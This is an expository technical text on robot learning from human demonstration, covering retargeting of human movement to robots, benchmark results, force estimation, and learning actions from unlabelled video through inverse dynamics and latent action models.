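If she would have to let go of the blanket to use a hand, the penalty for using a hand might be 5. She then prefers the forehead whenever $v > -2$, which is true even if she places no value on using it. Her choice is then almost no evidence about the reward, although the same movement is strong evidence when she can use a hand without letting go of the blanket.

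To draw that conclusion, the learner needs a model of the teacher's body, because it has to know what else she could have done and how hard that would have been. It needs this model even if the reward it infers doesn't depend on the body. Once the learner has separated the teacher's effort from her goal, it also has to replace her effort with the effort its own body would need.

The learner may be unable to reach the goal. If the reward is 1 for a cup on the shelf and 0 otherwise, an arm too short to reach the shelf scores 0 whether it leaves the cup on the counter, holds it in the air or drops it. A successful demonstration gives little evidence of how the teacher would rank these failures. The learner needs either a more detailed reward or a chance to ask the teacher.

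### The Imitator Game

*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests how well robots keep to a demonstrated task as less of the demonstration can be matched. A robot gets a video of a person doing a task and must do the task in its own scene. The scene differs from the video to one of four degrees, and the robot isn't told which. The examples below come from a demonstration of making tea with a tea bag, and the success rates are averages for four models on a real two-armed robot.

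| Level | Robot's scene | What can still match | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Same objects, same layout | The movement | 42% |
| L1 | The tea bag is in a different place | The final state of the objects | 42% |
| L2 | Loose tea leaves instead of a tea bag | The task, making tea | 39% |
| L3 | Matcha powder, which needs mixing instead of steeping | The purpose, a hot drink | 29% |

These rates are for five tasks absent from the main training data. The team trained each model on paired human and robot recordings of 15, 30 or 45 other tasks, then on ten demonstrations of each new task. Human evaluators who did not know the level judged whether each attempt succeeded.

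Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is functional substitution, the use of a different kind of object for the same purpose. The real-robot results after training on the tasks support this unevenly. About two thirds of the average drop from L2 to L3 comes from one model, XSkill, which learns skill codes shared by human and robot videos. XSkill's score fell from 56% to 29%, while another model scored 33% at both levels. On five tasks from the main training data, the average fell from 54% to 39%, but XSkill lost only six points.

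The drop did not appear in every test. When the models attempted new tasks on the real robot without the ten demonstrations, they did about as well at L3 as at L0, though success was low, with the best model averaging 29% across the levels. In simulation, no model did better than 13%, and success was lowest at L2 rather than L3. Zhou and colleagues attribute this pattern to their test design, because at L2 they had also switched which arm did the task, and at L3 the robot could often handle the substitute object in much the same way as the original.

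To check whether the models used the video, the team replaced it with one of an unrelated task. In simulation, one model's success rate on the original task fell from 67% to 0%, so it clearly depended on the video. Another model still succeeded 30% of the time, down from 81%, apparently because it could infer some of the tasks from the objects in front of it. A high score on familiar tasks is therefore not by itself evidence that a model has used the demonstration.

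One of the four models, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model and received a written description in place of the video. The description, which a person had checked, included the purpose of the task. After the extra training, π0.5's score still fell from 44% at L0 to 28% at L3. This is some evidence against the idea that knowing the goal solves most of the problem. However, the team had frozen the part of the network that reads the description, and a fully trained model might use the description better.

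Many failures had little to do with goals, such as grippers closing before they reached the object or letting go too early. When the task was to return a remote control to a box, some models at L3 picked up the remote convincingly but put it in the wrong place, while others failed to lift it high enough or dropped it before it reached the substitute container. A success rate does not distinguish between these failures.

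The benchmark varies the scene but keeps the difference between the human and robot bodies roughly constant. Its levels therefore measure how well a model adapts which parts of the behaviour it matches, but show little about how much success depends on the conversion from hands to grippers.

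## Recording demonstrations and converting human movement to robot movement

Two conversions lie between a teacher's hand and a robot's gripper, and Argall, Chernova and colleagues (2009), in *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration*, treat them separately. The *record mapping* leads from what the teacher did and perceived to what the recording contains. The *embodiment mapping* leads from the recording to states and actions the learner can have. If $z$ is an observation and $a$ an action, a demonstration passes through the record mapping $g_R$ and then the embodiment mapping $g_E$:

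$$(z,a)_{\text{teacher}} \;\xrightarrow{\;g_R\;}\; (z,a)_{\text{recorded}} \;\xrightarrow{\;g_E\;}\; (z,a)_{\text{learner}}.$$

A mapping is trivial if it changes nothing. When a camera films someone lifting a cup, neither the record mapping nor the embodiment mapping is trivial. The video contains no joint angles, so software has to estimate them from the images, and a further step has to convert the estimated hand movements into gripper movements. The embodiment mapping can only convert what was recorded, so it has no grip force to work with if nobody measured how hard the teacher squeezed the cup.

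### Ways to record a demonstration

| Recording method | Record mapping | Embodiment mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation: the teacher drives the robot with a joystick or virtual-reality controller | Trivial for movement | Trivial |
| Guiding by hand: the teacher takes hold of the robot and moves it | Trivial for movement | Trivial |
| Shadowing: the robot copies the teacher live and records itself | Not trivial | Trivial |
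| Sensors worn by the teacher | Nearly trivial for movement | Not trivial |
| Hand-held gripper: the teacher works with a copy of the robot's jaws | Nearly trivial for movement | Nearly trivial for the jaws, not for the arm |
| Outside camera | Not trivial | Not trivial |

In teleoperation, the teacher solves the correspondence problem herself each time she works out which push of the joystick will bring the gripper to the cup. *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) lists the effort of building an interface and the sometimes lengthy training of its users among the drawbacks. However, the teacher does not have to be in the same room as the robot, so a project can recruit many people remotely. Teleoperation also works for complicated machines such as many-fingered hands and underwater robots.

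Guiding a robot arm by hand takes little training, and the teacher cannot demonstrate a movement the arm is unable to make. But the teacher must stand next to the robot, and Ravichandar and colleagues report that even experts' recordings often need smoothing. Legged robots and robotic hands are much harder to guide this way.

In shadowing, software tracks the teacher and converts her posture while she moves, so the recording already consists of robot states and actions. *Social Humanoid* (2026) does this with a neural network that translates a person's movement into a code shared with a *humanoid*, a robot with roughly human limbs. Forcing matching human and robot poses to share a code during training reduced the average error in the robot's joint positions from 12.52 cm to 2.79 cm.

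A motion-capture suit or sensor glove measures the teacher's movement accurately, but the embodiment mapping must then account for all the differences between the teacher's body and the robot's. *SEED-UMI* (2026) reduces those differences by fitting the same exoskeleton to the person's hand and the robot's. The robot first moves its fingers so that software can learn which joint positions correspond to each exoskeleton reading. It then replays the demonstrations on real objects, and the software corrects the mapping wherever the robot's readings differ from the teacher's.

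People can collect data for robots without a robot by using a hand-held gripper. The device in *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) is portable and cheap enough for non-experts in different places to use, and robots learned from its recordings to wash a dirty dish, fold a sweater with two arms and toss objects. Demonstrating with a gripper is somewhat less natural, since the teacher has to pick up a cup with two jaws instead of fingers. Some differences also remain when the person and the robot share a gripper. *Doing More with Less* (2026) proposes using the same robotic hands for demonstration and for autonomous work, and notes that the arms and cameras would still differ.

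Recording with an outside camera requires the least from the teacher, who just does the task, and it scales best. However, it makes the software harder to build. Ravichandar and colleagues list hidden body parts, fast movements and sensor noise as problems for the recording, and the system still needs a written or learned mapping from human movement to robot movement.

### A two-link arm

An example shows what the embodiment mapping must determine. A teacher's arm and a robot's arm move in a plane, each with its shoulder at (0, 0), and an elbow angle of 0° means a straight arm. The teacher's upper arm is 0.30 m long and her forearm is 0.25 m. Her shoulder is at 0° and her elbow at 90°, which puts her hand on a cup at (0.30, 0.25). The robot's two links are 0.20 m each.

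| Rule for the robot | Shoulder | Elbow | Position of the robot's hand | Distance from the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the teacher's angles | 0° | 90° | (0.20, 0.20) | 0.11 m |
| Match the teacher's hand | 27° | 25° | (0.30, 0.25) | 0 |
| Match the hand after scaling its position to the robot's arm length | −5° | 90° | (0.22, 0.18) | 0.11 m |

Copying the angles preserves the posture but misses the cup by $\sqrt{0.10^2+0.05^2}\approx 0.11$ m. To match the hand, the robot has to work backwards from a position to the joint angles that produce it, a calculation called *inverse kinematics*. For two links of lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$ and a hand at $(x,y)$, the law of cosines gives the elbow angle $\theta$:

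$$\cos\theta=\frac{x^2+y^2-l_1^2-l_2^2}{2\,l_1 l_2}=\frac{0.1525-0.08}{0.08}\approx 0.906,\quad\text{so}\quad \theta\approx 25^\circ.$$

The robot's arm is now almost straight. If the teacher moves her hand another centimetre away from her shoulder, her elbow opens by about 3°, while the robot's opens by 25°, leaving its arm fully extended. Scaling the hand's position by the ratio of the arm lengths, 0.40 to 0.55, restores a comfortable bend in the robot's elbow. But the cup is still at its original distance, so the robot misses it again.

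The robot can also reach the cup with its elbow bent the other way, at a shoulder angle of 52° and an elbow angle of −25°. Software that chose between the two solutions separately in each frame could flip the elbow by 50° while the hand stayed still.

### Retargeting as optimisation

*Retargeting* means computing learner movements that match recorded human ones. Most robots have too many joints for a formula like the one above, so the software searches numerically. A typical objective for the joint angles $q_t$ at frame $t$ is

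$$\min_{q_t}\;\sum_k w_k\,\lVert p_{k,t}-f_k(q_t)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert q_t-q_{t-1}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_{\min}\le q_t\le q_{\max}.$$

Here $p_{k,t}$ is the target position of keypoint $k$, such as a hand or foot, and $f_k(q_t)$ is the position of the corresponding point on the robot when its joint angles are $q_t$. The weight $w_k$ sets how much that keypoint matters. The term with $\lambda$ penalises sudden changes between frames, which discourages elbow flips, and the last condition keeps each joint within its limits.

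In the two-link example, if the robot's elbow cannot open beyond 40°, the robot can get no closer than about 1.5 cm to the cup. If the elbow can move freely but is also a keypoint, matching the teacher's hand puts the robot's elbow 0.15 m from hers, compared with 0.10 m when the robot copies her angles. The weights therefore determine whether the robot sacrifices posture or reach, which makes them part of the error measure $d$, whatever the programmer intended.

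Another option is to convert joint angles directly. Alissandrakis and colleagues do this with a *correspondence matrix* $C$, whose entry $w_{ij}$ sets how strongly the teacher's joint $i$ drives the learner's joint $j$. Multiplying the row of the teacher's joint angles by the matrix gives the learner's target angles:

$$S_{\text{target}}=S_{\text{teacher}}\,C.$$

With the identity matrix, the learner copies every angle. A weight of −1 reverses a joint's movement, and swapping left and right as well produces a mirror image. A column of zeros leaves one of the learner's joints out of the comparison. The matrix also defines an error measure, the sum of the differences between the target angles and the ones the learner reaches.

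One teacher joint can control several learner joints. In one simulation, sensors tracked only a person's waist and hands, so the line from waist to hand controlled the humanoid's shoulder, elbow and wrist, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. When the line rose 40°, the joints turned 40°, 20° and 10°. In another simulation, the teacher's right arm moved a robot dog's neck and head, and her left arm moved its tail, which has no human equivalent.

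A fixed matrix works well for waves and postures but poorly for reaching. In the two-link example, if the teacher's elbow drives the robot's shoulder with weight 0.303 and its elbow with weight 0.278, the robot's hand lands on the cup. If the teacher then bends her elbow to 120°, the same weights put the robot's hand more than 10 cm from hers.

### Following the movement under real physics

This kind of retargeting is purely geometric and ignores mass and balance, so the resulting movement may require a robot to lean until it falls. Researchers usually deal with this by training a policy to follow the retargeted movement in a physics simulator. At each step, the policy receives the target pose and the state of the robot's body, sends commands to the motors, and earns a reward for staying close to the target. The policy can depart slightly from the target where following it exactly is physically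 impossible, but the attempt ends if the robot falls or strays too far. Researchers vary masses, pushes and sensor noise during training to prepare the policy for the real robot.

This second step can hide faults in the first, because a policy may learn to follow even a poor reference if the rewards are adjusted enough. In *Retargeting Matters*, Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) therefore compared retargeting methods under one training procedure without such tuning. They retargeted 21 recorded movements, from a five-second walk to two-minute dances, to the G1, a humanoid made by Unitree. They used two existing open-source methods, PHC and ProtoMotions, and their own, General Motion Retargeting (GMR). They also included Unitree's retargeted version of the same movements, whose method is not public.

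GMR begins with a list, written by the user, of which human body parts correspond to which robot parts. *Experimental and causal view on information integration in autonomous agents* (2016) had proposed inferring such mappings from the hardware specifications of the agents involved, but here a person still supplies the pairs. GMR then aligns the two bodies in a rest pose and scales the human positions. For body part $b$, with the hips or a similar central part as the root,

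$$p_b^{\text{target}}=\frac{h}{h_{\text{ref}}}\Big[s_b\,(p_b-p_{\text{root}})+s_{\text{root}}\,p_{\text{root}}\Big],$$

where $h$ is the person's height, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference height and $s_b$ is a scale factor for that part. Separate factors allow for a robot with, say, short legs and long arms. The root has a single factor for all directions, which the team found crucial for preventing feet from sliding.

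Next, GMR solves the inverse kinematics twice. The first pass matches the orientations of all the listed parts but the positions of only the hands and feet. The second starts from the first pass's solution and matches every position. Each frame starts from the previous frame's solution. At the end, GMR shifts the whole movement up or down so that the lowest point touches the floor.

For 14 of the 21 movements, the policies succeeded in more than 98% of simulated trials whichever version they learned from. For the other seven, success depended on the retargeting method. PHC sank the robot into the floor during two long dances, by 60 cm in one case, and the resulting policies almost never finished. ProtoMotions made the legs pass through each other in a run with stops and starts, and the success rate in a second simulator was 26%, compared with 100% with GMR. GMR introduced sudden jumps at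 the waist in one dance, which cut the success rate for that dance to 51%. Policies trained on Unitree's version were nearly perfect throughout.

The results come from one robot and one collection of movements that don't involve objects. They can also depend heavily on details of the test. One policy trained on PHC's version of a turn succeeded 14% of the time when the reference started at its first frame and 100% when it started 49 frames later.

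*ViT-H* (2026) warns that, because GMR starts each frame from the last, a bad solution at the beginning can spread through the whole movement. To avoid this, it runs GMR several times from different starting points. *Sample, Simulate, Select* (2026) compared GMR with a simpler rule that matches only limb directions. Over 200 movements, the simulated robot stayed upright in 86.0% with GMR and 83.5% with the simpler rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The simpler rule did better on walking and similar movements (95.0% against 83.3%), while GMR did better on squats and bends.

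Choosing which movements to train on may help as much as converting them better. *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) cites a finding that a carefully chosen subset can train a better tracking policy than a larger unfiltered collection. A robot trained this way is more reliable, but the selection may remove movements that people wanted it to learn.

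### Why matching positions loses contact

When software scales a person's movement down to a robot's size, boxes and stairs stay the same size. In the two-link example, scaling left the robot's hand 0.11 m short of the cup. When the movement involves holding a box between two arms, scaling can instead put the robot's hands inside the box.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRetarget*, try to preserve contact by treating the body and its surroundings as one structure. They join keypoints on the body to points on the object and the ground, forming a mesh. For each point $p_i$, they compute its offset from the average of its $n_i$ neighbours $N(i)$:

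$$L(p_i)=p_i-\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j\in N(i)}p_j.$$

The software then looks for the robot pose that changes these offsets least. If a person's palm rests against the side of a box, the palm's neighbours include points on that side, so the robot's palm must keep nearly the same offset from those points. The objective also has a smoothness term like the one above. Strict constraints prevent the robot from passing through objects or exceeding its joints' angle and speed limits. The robot's foot must also stay in place whenever the person's foot did in the recording.

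Yang and colleagues compared their method with three others on recordings of people carrying boxes. They then trained policies with identical settings in simulation.

| Method | Share of hand contact kept | Share of time with bodies overlapping | Average deepest overlap | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHC | 96% | 68% | 5.1 cm | 71% |
| GMR | 99% | 83% | 8.5 cm | 51% |
| VideoMimic | 77% | 60% | 7.5 cm | 4% |
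| OmniRetarget | 96% | about 0% | 1.3 cm | 82% |

GMR kept the most contact only because it so often put the robot's hands inside the box. A contact score alone would have ranked it first, although its policies succeeded about half the time. PHC, the weakest method in Araújo and colleagues' tests, did better than GMR here, so neither ranking carries over to the other kind of task. Yang and colleagues tuned the competing methods, starting from their public default settings, but someone else's tuning might have narrowed the gaps.

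OmniRetarget's policies succeeded 95% of the time on recordings of people climbing and crawling over terrain, compared with 79% for GMR. On flat ground with no objects, policies trained on OmniRetarget and policies trained on Unitree's data both succeeded 100% of the time. One would expect these results if OmniRetarget's advantage comes from preserving contact.

The same optimisation can compute a new movement from the same human recording when a box is moved or its shape is changed. Policies trained on such variations succeeded 79.1% of the time across them. A real G1 also carried a 4.6 kg chair to a platform, used it to climb up, and leapt off. The policies had no camera and no information about where objects were, so they followed a prepared movement and would have continued even if someone had removed the chair.

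The mesh did not account for every difference between the human and robot bodies. In a flip off a wall, a human foot bends at the arch to keep its grip, while the G1's foot is rigid and has to be placed flatter against the wall. The team dropped the reward for matching foot orientation and allowed larger position errors at the hands and feet. The real robot then completed the flip in all five attempts.

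### Hand2Robot: from a hand to two jaws

Some projects train a large network on hand tracks alongside robot data so that it learns to convert hand movements to those of a two-jaw gripper. Akash and colleagues' Hand2Robot instead uses a separate rule for each of six types of contact. The replays described earlier succeeded about twice as often with these rules as with rules that treated every grasp alike.

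The conversion has several steps:

1. The phone on the teacher's headband records colour video, depth and its own position. A printed marker in the workspace gives all the recordings a common frame of reference.
2. Software fits a model of a hand with 21 joints to the video and uses the depth readings to get its true size and distance.
3. A neural network identifies the type of contact and divides the movement into approach, final alignment, grasp, transport and release. It learned from only 18.9 minutes of labelled recordings, and classified 97.9% of held-out clips correctly.
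4. The rule for that type of contact produces a *contact frame*, consisting of the point where the jaws should close, the direction in which they approach and the direction in which they close. For a pinch, the point lies where thumb and finger meet. When the hand wraps around a handle, it lies at the palm, shifted towards the fingers. For a push, the palm serves as the pushing surface and the jaws stay in a fixed position.
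5. The software discards everything before the final alignment, along with the second half of the release, and plans its own approach from wherever the robot starts. Inverse kinematics checks that the robot can reach each pose. If this fails in more than 20% of frames, the software discards the demonstration.

The fifth step is to decide which parts of the behaviour do not need to match. For example, the path a person's hand takes into the scene contains little information about the task and may start where the robot cannot reach.

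A policy also needs images that look like those from the robot's cameras. Some projects edit the human video so that the hand looks like a gripper. Akash and colleagues instead rendered the images from scans of the room, the objects and the robot, then used the converted demonstrations to train π0.5, the vision-language-action model also used in the Imitator Game tests. Across six tasks that experts had demonstrated, such as serving coffee or moving a pan and a tomato to a stove, the policies completed 85.0% of trials on a four-legged robot with an arm and 80.0% on a wheeled one. A trial counted as complete only if the robot did every step without help.

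To compare demonstration methods, the team recruited three adults aged 28 to 85 who had never used the two controllers tested, a SpaceMouse (a desktop device for steering in three dimensions) and a Meta Quest 3 virtual-reality system. Each person practised for 15 minutes, then used each method to record 20 demonstrations of picking up a cube and putting it in a bowl. The team trained a separate policy for each combination of person and method, and ran it 30 times on the four-legged robot. Policies trained on the hand demonstrations succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the SpaceMouse and 12.2% for the Meta Quest 3.

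The hand demonstrations gave the best policy for all three people, and their results varied little from person to person, while results with the controllers varied a great deal. This fits the idea that teleoperation leaves the correspondence problem to the teacher, and that some teachers solve it much better than others. But everyone used the methods in the same order, with their own hands last, so they had practised the task most by then. The methods also differed in where the training images came from, so the result compares whole systems, not just ways of demonstrating. It also isn't evidence for the six rules in particular, because picking up a cube involves only one type of grasp. The approach looks promising for home users, based on three people and one easy task, but a trained operator might well get equally good results with a controller.

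### Force

Positions do not show how hard a robot should hold an object, even if it matches them perfectly. A person's fingers are in the same place on a rigid cup whether they press with 2 newtons or 20. Neither a camera nor a motion-capture suit that measures only joint angles can detect the difference.

Small position errors make this worse. An error of 5 mm would be excellent for a wave, but it matters when a robot grips a cup. Suppose the gripper's motor acts like a spring, pushing back towards its target position with 2 newtons for every millimetre it is displaced. If the target is 5 mm inside the cup's surface, the jaw presses with 10 newtons. If it is 5 mm outside, the jaw never touches the cup.

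Simulation can supply some of the missing forces. OmniRetarget trained policies in simulation to carry boxes, although no one had measured how hard the people in the recordings pressed. The policies had to produce motor commands that kept the box in the right place, and the team varied the box's mass between 0.1 and 2 kg. This approach requires a simulator that models contact roughly correctly and a reference for where the object should go.

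Otherwise, the record mapping has to include force. Teleoperation does not automatically record force, even though the robot touches the object. *SEED-UMI* reports that an operator who cannot feel the contact can close the hand too far, and the replayed movement then presses hard enough to damage fragile objects. An exoskeleton or a hand-held gripper lets the teacher feel the object. The device in *RUMI* (2026) adds haptic feedback to a hand-held gripper modelled on a commercial robot gripper, and several other devices based on the Universal Manipulation Interface measure force or touch. *Doing More with Less* suggests putting the same force sensors on the wrist during demonstration and use, which would make the embodiment mapping for those measurements nearly trivial.

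Hand2Robot estimates force from electrical activity in the teacher's forearm muscles, measured by an armband that leaves the fingers free. A short session with a grip meter calibrates the signal. With force estimates added, average success on the six expert tasks rose from 85.0% to 88.9% on the four-legged robot and from 80.0% to 87.8% on the wheeled one. The stove task improved most, from 53.3% to 73.3% and from 46.7% to 70.0%, respectively. Several other tasks did not change, and one had one fewer successful trial. In a separate study, three people aged 55 to 87 demonstrated picking up a tomato, and force estimates improved the policy in all five pairings of person and robot.

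The force estimates are rough. The predicted peak force averaged between 0.79 and 1.61 times the measured peak, depending on the session, and Akash and colleagues caution that the muscle signal cannot be used to tell how much pressure there is at each point of contact or whether the object is slipping.

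## Learning from video that contains no action labels

Hand2Robot's recordings came with depth readings and the camera's position, which most video of people doing things lacks. A video of someone moving a cup from a counter to a shelf records a series of states but no actions, and behaviour cloning needs both. The actions are missing even when the teacher and learner use identical controls. For example, a recording of a computer game shows a character turning left but not which key the player pressed.

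### Inferring the action from its effect

An *inverse dynamics model* infers which action led from one observation to the next. For successive states $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, it gives the probability of each possible action, $P(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1})$.

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, use such a model in four steps:

1. Before any demonstration, the learner acts at random and records each action together with the states before and after it.
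2. It fits the inverse dynamics model to this record by finding the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. The model uses only the part of the state that describes the learner itself, such as its joint angles, so it doesn't depend on the task.
3. It applies the model to each pair of successive states in the demonstration and labels the pair with the most probable action.
4. It trains a policy by behaviour cloning on the demonstrated states and the inferred actions.

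Suppose one command has always moved the learner's elbow from 30° to 32°. If the demonstrator's elbow makes the same movement, the learner labels that movement with the command.

The learner can do the random phase once, somewhere safe, and reuse the model for many tasks. In several simulated domains, the method performed about as well as existing imitation methods that had access to the teacher's actions or needed much more practice, and it learned faster once demonstrations were available. An earlier method, described in the survey *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019), applied an inverse model to video frames and had the robot carry out the inferred actions directly. Cloning several demonstrations instead gives a policy that can generalise beyond any one of them.

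An arm that moves at random will rarely close its jaws on a cup, so it learns little about grasping. Torabi and colleagues therefore also describe a version in which the learner tries its new policy, adds the results to its record, refits the model and repeats. This helps only if the policy reaches the situations where the model makes mistakes.

### Video PreTraining

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) avoided the exploration problem by paying people to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools, while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. In recordings held back for testing, an inverse dynamics model trained on 1,962 hours of this play identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movements.

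The team then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web and filtered out clips that showed other game modes, logos or players' faces. They used the inverse model to label the remaining 70,000 hours or so, then trained a policy on those labels by behaviour cloning.

This works because labelling an action is easier than choosing one. The inverse model can use the frames before and after an action, while a policy has to predict the action from past frames alone. When the team trained both on the same labelled recordings, the inverse model needed roughly a hundredth as much data as the policy.

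The cloned policy learned to chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and sometimes build a crafting table, which takes a proficient player about 970 actions. It built 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further training by reinforcement learning, it could make diamond tools, which take proficient people more than 20 minutes. A policy trained from scratch by reinforcement learning could barely collect a log.

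Baker and colleagues suggested that the approach could extend to ordinary computer use. Recordings of people editing photos or booking flights would suit it well, because a software agent can use the same mouse and keyboard commands as a person.

### Why a human hand breaks the method

Both methods assume that the teacher and learner share an action space. The recording lacks the actions, but once the learner infers them, it can execute them unchanged, so the embodiment mapping is trivial.

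This assumption fails when the video shows a human hand. Suppose a robot arm trains an inverse model on its own experience and then applies it to a video of a hand lifting a cup. The training images contained no hands, so the output may be arbitrary. Better image recognition would solve only part of the problem, because no single command to a two-jaw gripper has the same effect as rolling a pen between thumb and fingers. The model will still output a command, because it assigns probabilities only to the robot's own actions, and those probabilities must add up to one.

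Retargeting from tracked hands is one solution. Another is to train on labels that don't have to be robot commands in the first place.

### Latent actions

A *latent action model* invents its own labels by training two networks together. The encoder $E$ receives a frame $o$ and a later frame $o'$, and compresses the change between them into a short code $z$, the *latent action*. The decoder $D$ receives only $o$ and $z$, and must predict the later frame:

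$$z = E(o,o'), \qquad \hat{o}' = D(o,z), \qquad \text{minimise } \lVert \hat{o}'-o' \rVert^2.$$

The code has to be small because otherwise the encoder could pass the whole later frame to the decoder. Many models build the code from a fixed list of entries called the *codebook*.

If a hand lifts a cup by 2 cm, the decoder can copy the counter and the wall from the first frame and needs the code only for the movement. Ideally, a rising gripper would get the same code as a rising hand, so the model would have found a correspondence between the two without anyone specifying it.

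Using a large amount of unlabelled video, a policy can then learn to predict the code from the current frame. Another network learns to turn codes into commands, using a smaller set of robot recordings that include actions.

### Codes that capture the wrong change

The training objective rewards a code for describing any change that helps predict the later frame, whether or not the teacher caused it. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed this with a simplified model in which both networks are linear and

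$$o' = o + q + \varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the change the agent causes and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. If neither depends on the current frame, training is equivalent to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The code captures the largest changes, whatever caused them.

Suppose the hand's movement has a variance of 1, the camera's shake has a variance of 4, and the code has room for one number. Describing only the hand leaves an average squared error of 4, while describing only the camera leaves 1, so training favours the code that describes the camera. With room for two numbers, the code describes both, and a policy trained on it must also learn to predict camera shake.

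In simulations by Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, the learned code captured outside changes at every code size when those changes had four times the variance of the agent's. When the outside changes were weaker, the code captured the agent's changes first. Random noise spread evenly over the observations did little harm. Action labels for 1% of the data were enough to correct the codes if the model also had to predict those actions from the codes.

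The analysis also suggests that expert demonstrations can be poor data for learning codes. If a teacher always reaches straight for the cup, the decoder can predict the reach from the current frame, so the code doesn't need to describe it. More varied behaviour, including some clumsy attempts, would help.

Video from a head-mounted camera is especially prone to these problems because the view changes whenever the wearer's head moves. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that codes learned from such video tend to describe camera motion. They also prove, for the linear model, that when the background varies enough, details of the later frame's background leak into the code because the decoder has no other source for them.

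To look for leakage in a real model, they used two versions of each robot video, in which different robot bodies made the same movement. They gave the encoder a first frame from one version and a later frame from the other. The decoder drew something close to the second body, whereas a code that described only the movement would have led it to draw the first body in its new position. On a standard scale of image similarity, the prediction was 7.3 decibels worse than usual as a picture of the first body, but only 1.9 decibels worse as a picture of the second.

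This test is evidence that a code can contain a body's appearance, but weaker evidence of how much it does so in ordinary video, where a robot's body doesn't normally change between frames. Encoding appearance is still a serious problem for learning from people, because a code that describes a hand's appearance won't match the code for a gripper.

Codes that describe the wrong change also make policies worse. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) reports that one standard method's performance fell by a factor of 2.7 with moving backgrounds, and by a factor of 4.4 when the camera position and colours varied too. In *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions* (2026), moving distractors reduced success to almost zero. Success recovered when the decoder had to predict the next frame without the distractors, but the researchers could make such frames only because they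 had rendered every scene twice.

Another remedy is to train the code to predict how pixels move within the agent's outline. *Segment to Focus* (2026) shows that this can fail when background motion spills over the edge of the outline, because the code then has to represent that motion too.

### Tying codes to robot movement

Lee and colleagues show that several remedies work by making the code for an action the same against different backgrounds. One of these takes the code from one view of an action and uses it to predict the next frame in another view. *HARP-VLA* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea across different bodies. It uses pairs of videos in which a person and a robot do the same task in a similar way, with their timing matched. The encoder produces a code from the human clip, and the decoder uses that code and the robot's current frame to predict the robot's next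 frame. The same is done from robot to human. Information about how the human hand looks is little use for predicting a robot's frame, so training discourages the encoder from including it in the code.

On four real tasks, such as pressing a button and flipping a cup, the resulting policy succeeded in 76.3% of trials, compared with 69.2% for π0.5 and 38.4% for UniVLA, an earlier latent action method. Zhu and colleagues caution that the systems also differed in their networks, training data and camera inputs. Their method depends on paired videos, which are expensive to collect, but it still worked fairly well with 5% of the original pairs. With that reduction, the average number of tasks completed in a simulated test of five in a row fell from 4.48 to 4.21.

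Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SALA*, use language to avoid the need for pairs. Each training clip gets a short description, such as "grasp the cup". For human clip $i$, the similarity between its description and those of the robot clips gives a set of target weights $P_i$. The similarity between their codes gives another set, $Q_i$, and training reduces the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_j P_{ij}\log Q_{ij}.$$

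Suppose the robot clips are "grasp the bottle" and "place the cup", with target weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the human code is equally close to both robot codes, the loss is 0.69. Moving it towards the code for grasping the bottle can reduce the loss to its minimum of 0.50. This step changes only the human codes. The robot codes are the reference points because a separate decoder must be able to reconstruct the robot's recorded actions from them.

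The team tested SALA on a robot with two many-fingered hands, using four tasks that included pouring and assembling gears. It succeeded in 72.5% of 80 trials, compared with 63.75% for the best competing method, OpenWAM-α. A version without latent actions succeeded in only 27.5%, but it also couldn't use human video, so the gap doesn't show how much the language step contributed by itself. When the team used only a tenth of the human demonstrations for each task, SALA's success rate fell to 53.75%.

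The descriptions also limit how finely SALA can match behaviour. "Grasp the cup" describes both a pinch at the rim and a hand wrapped around the side, so any finer distinction has to come from the images.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAP*, first compress recorded robot trajectories into codes from a codebook of 256 entries and train a decoder to turn the codes back into trajectories, so each code stands for something a robot can do. A second network then learns to infer these codes from video, with a separate codebook for irrelevant changes such as a shifting background. For robot clips, a *contrastive loss* pulls the code inferred from the video towards the code of the action the robot took and pushes it away from the codes of other actions. Human clips have no robot action to match, so their target comes from a slowly updated copy of the second network, which links them to robot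 movement only indirectly.

CLAP's clearest gains came on tasks with new combinations of objects. The robot had to put two named flowers in a vase, but its own demonstrations covered only two combinations of flowers. Adding human videos of other combinations raised CLAP's success rate on new combinations from 10% to 45%, while UniVLA's rose only from 5% to 10%.

The human videos seem to have helped mainly with choosing the right flowers. In 20 attempts with human video and 20 without, the robot reached for the wrong flower eight times without the video and never with it. It failed to place the flowers seven times without the video and nine times with it, although twice as many attempts reached the placing stage with the video. The people in the videos had also imitated a gripper by only opening and closing their hands, so they had already done part of the mapping from hand to gripper.

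The team also tried estimating hand positions from ordinary video and converting them to gripper positions. The estimates were so noisy that they sometimes made the policy worse.

Image codes often capture where a hand goes but miss what its fingers do. *GALA* (2026) addresses this by adding a second code, based on 1,024 points on the surface of the hand or gripper. A decoder must predict the final shape from the starting shape and this code. Human hands, robot hands and grippers all share the same codebook.

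A small network could predict a robot's finger movements with an average error of 7.6° when given the shape code, compared with 15.1° when given only image codes. On four real tasks, GALA's policy succeeded in 75.5% of trials and HARP-VLA's in 71.5%. With 50 trials per task, that gap could be due to chance.

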